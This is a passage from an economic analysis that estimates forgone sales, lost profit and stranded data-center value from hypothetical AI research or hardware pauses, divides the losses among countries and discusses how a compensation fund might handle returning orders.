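Other sellers' sales rise and fall in proportion to Nvidia's. In the high case for a research halt, owners rent half of their idle chips to inference customers, who therefore buy no new chips. An extra customer can either rent an idle chip or buy a new one, so crediting both would count the same offset twice.

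A hardware halt stops all of the sellers' AI sales in the table above. Inference customers could not buy new chips, so they would probably take all the idle research chips. The only stranded value would then be the 6 percent yearly interest on empty buildings, which make up 35 percent of about $650 billion of hyperscaler spending in 2026.

No published source gives totals like these. They are original calculations from the inputs above, in billions of dollars, with the low and high cases in brackets:

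| Pause | Length | Forgone sales | Lost profit | Stranded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run cap | 1 year | 2 (0–17) | 1 (0–14) | Under 1 (0–4) |
| Run cap | 2 years | 3 (0–35) | 3 (0–27) | 1 (0–8) |
| Research halt | 1 year | 51 (6–234) | 41 (5–185) | 12 (1–25) |
| Research halt | 2 years | 103 (13–468) | 81 (10–370) | 24 (2–51) |
| Hardware halt | 1 year | 540 (419–867) | 427 (332–685) | 7 (0–14) |
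| Hardware halt | 2 years | 1,080 (839–1,733) | 854 (663–1,370) | 14 (0–28) |

Forgone sales include accelerators and tools but leave out memory and wafers, which are already part of the accelerator's price. Lost profit and stranded value can be added together because sellers bear the lost profit and owners bear the stranded value, but forgone sales should not be added to either.

The two-year figures assume sales would have stayed level without a pause. 董 reports that SK hynix expects cloud companies' capital spending to grow by more than 60 percent in 2027. If the second year's lost profit were 60 percent larger, the total for a two-year research halt would be $105 billion instead of $81 billion.

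The totals leave out builders and makers of electrical and cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $14 billion for things other than computing hardware. In a hardware halt, these builders and equipment makers could lose more than $200 billion a year in sales, though their profit per dollar of sales is probably much smaller than Nvidia's. The totals also leave out most Chinese companies because few reliable figures exist for them.

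The run cap figures could also be too low, because they leave out hardware that companies would have ordered for larger future runs.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time for a one-year research halt, where lost profit and stranded value together are $53 billion in the central case:

| Input changed | Range | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| New chip sales and owners' income replaced by inference | 90 percent of both, to no sales and half of owners' income | $11–93 billion |
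| Nvidia's yearly sales without a pause | $334–690 billion | $43–77 billion |
| Exposed share | 15–27 percent | $41–75 billion |
| Book value of AI data centers | $650 billion–1.5 trillion | $48–58 billion |
| HBM sales recovered by making ordinary memory | All to none | $49–53 billion |
| Nvidia's lost profit per dollar | 67–75 cents | $51–54 billion |

Inference demand affects the total most, and it is also the input with the weakest evidence. Disagreement over Nvidia's margin could change the total by only $3 billion.

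The design of the pause matters more than any of these inputs. In the central case, a hardware halt costs about eight times as much as a research halt, and a research halt costs more than 30 times as much as a run cap. Negotiators could reduce compensation far more by leaving chip sales legal than by bargaining over the forecasts.

### Gains and losses within one country

A government that claimed on behalf of its whole economy would have to subtract what its companies saved:

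net loss = sellers' lost profit + owners' stranded value − s × buyers' reduced spending

Here s is the fraction of the saved money that buyers would not have earned back. It is 0 if the chips would have earned back exactly what they cost, and 1 if they would have earned nothing.

The United States has the largest sellers and buyers. In a one-year research halt, its sellers would lose about $34 billion of profit and its data-center owners about $10 billion of asset value. Its buyers would spend about $37 billion less on accelerators. The net loss would be $43 billion if s is zero, $39 billion if it is 0.1 and $6 billion if it is 1.

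Setting s to 1 is unrealistic, because research also produces better products. But s could be well above 0.1 for companies that do much of their research to keep up with rivals, since a global pause would stop the rivals too.

South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands buy far fewer accelerators than the United States, so savings on those purchases would offset little of their suppliers' lost sales. A research halt might therefore cost South Korea more than the United States relative to the size of their economies, even though Nvidia's claim would be much larger than SK hynix's.

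Rent for computing could also be counted twice. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic was spending at a yearly rate of almost $40 billion by the third quarter. If half of this combined spending was for research, a research halt would affect about $45 billion of yearly rent. Either the cloud companies would lose this rent or the developers would pay for computing they could not use for research, so only one side should claim the loss.

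Cloud companies would probably prefer to claim lost rent, because it includes their profit as well as the cost of the chips. Even if they rented half of this computing to other customers at the same price, they would lose about $22 billion a year, minus any savings on electricity. That loss covers only two developers, yet it is more than the central estimate of stranded value for all owners.

Netting gains against losses gives the country's overall loss but does not compensate the people and companies that lost money. Nvidia's shareholders would still lose money even if Meta saved the same amount. If a fund paid the US government only the net loss, the government would have to tax the companies that gained, use public money, or leave Nvidia uncompensated.

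### How the total divides among countries

The central estimates for one year, before subtracting buyers' savings, divide roughly as follows:

| Country | Main claimants | Research halt | Hardware halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Micron, toolmakers, hyperscalers | $43.2 billion | $359 billion |
| South Korea | SK hynix, Samsung | $3.2 billion | $34 billion |
| Taiwan | TSMC | $2.0 billion | $21 billion |
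| Netherlands | ASML | $1.4 billion | $14 billion |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron | $0.4 billion | $4 billion |
| Others | Data-center owners | $2.4 billion | $1 billion |

The table assigns 80 percent of HBM losses to South Korea because Micron's share of the market was about a fifth. Micron's HBM sales were nearly $2 billion in a 2025 quarter for which Epoch AI estimated the world market at about $9.5 billion. The table also assumes that American companies make 70 percent of the tools that ASML does not make, and that Tokyo Electron makes the rest.

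American companies are assumed to own 80 percent of the data centers in this calculation, which is the 71 percent that Epoch AI attributes to the five largest plus an allowance for smaller American owners. Outside investors share the ownership of some sites, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* advises against using its figures for financial analysis. A claims body would need to find out who paid for each site.

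The United States accounts for over 80 percent of the loss in both cases. If it compensated its own companies, the remaining claims from other countries would total about $9 billion a year in a research halt and $75 billion a year in a hardware halt. An international fund could plausibly raise $9 billion a year, which is about three times what the UN Compensation Commission paid in an average year, adjusted for inflation. The $75 billion is far beyond any past treaty fund.

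Contracts could shift these shares. If Nvidia had to pay SK hynix for memory it could not use, part of South Korea's loss would become an American one. The two governments would have to agree on who bore the loss before either submitted a claim.

### Sales that return after the pause

The totals above count every missing sale as permanently lost. If the pause had a fixed end date, some customers would order again when training resumed, and the fund should deduct the profit on those orders. It should also discount later amounts.

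In the central case, a two-year research halt costs sellers $40.5 billion of profit in each year. Suppose 30 percent of that profit, or $24.3 billion, comes back in the year after the pause. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the loss when the pause begins is

$40.5 billion ÷ 1.1 + $40.5 billion ÷ 1.1² − $24.3 billion ÷ 1.1³ = $52 billion

Discounting lowers the $81 billion to $70 billion, and the returning orders remove another $18 billion. If every order came back in the third year, the loss would be $9 billion.

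A full recovery is unlikely. Developers would not need two years of missed experiments all at once, and they might do the work on newer chips or with more efficient methods. Chip factories could also be too full to take the returning orders, as in the ASML example.

Some chip orders could return before the pause ends. A research halt leaves chip sales legal, so developers could take delivery of new accelerators in the last months and start training as soon as the pause ended. These sales would reduce the sellers' losses, but a claims body would miss them if it stopped counting sales too early.

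A fund could deal with the uncertainty by paying the $52 billion during the pause and holding back the other $18 billion. It would pay the rest only if orders had not recovered a year after the end date. If governments extended the pause, the fund would have to recalculate both amounts, because the sellers would lose more sales and any recovery would come later.
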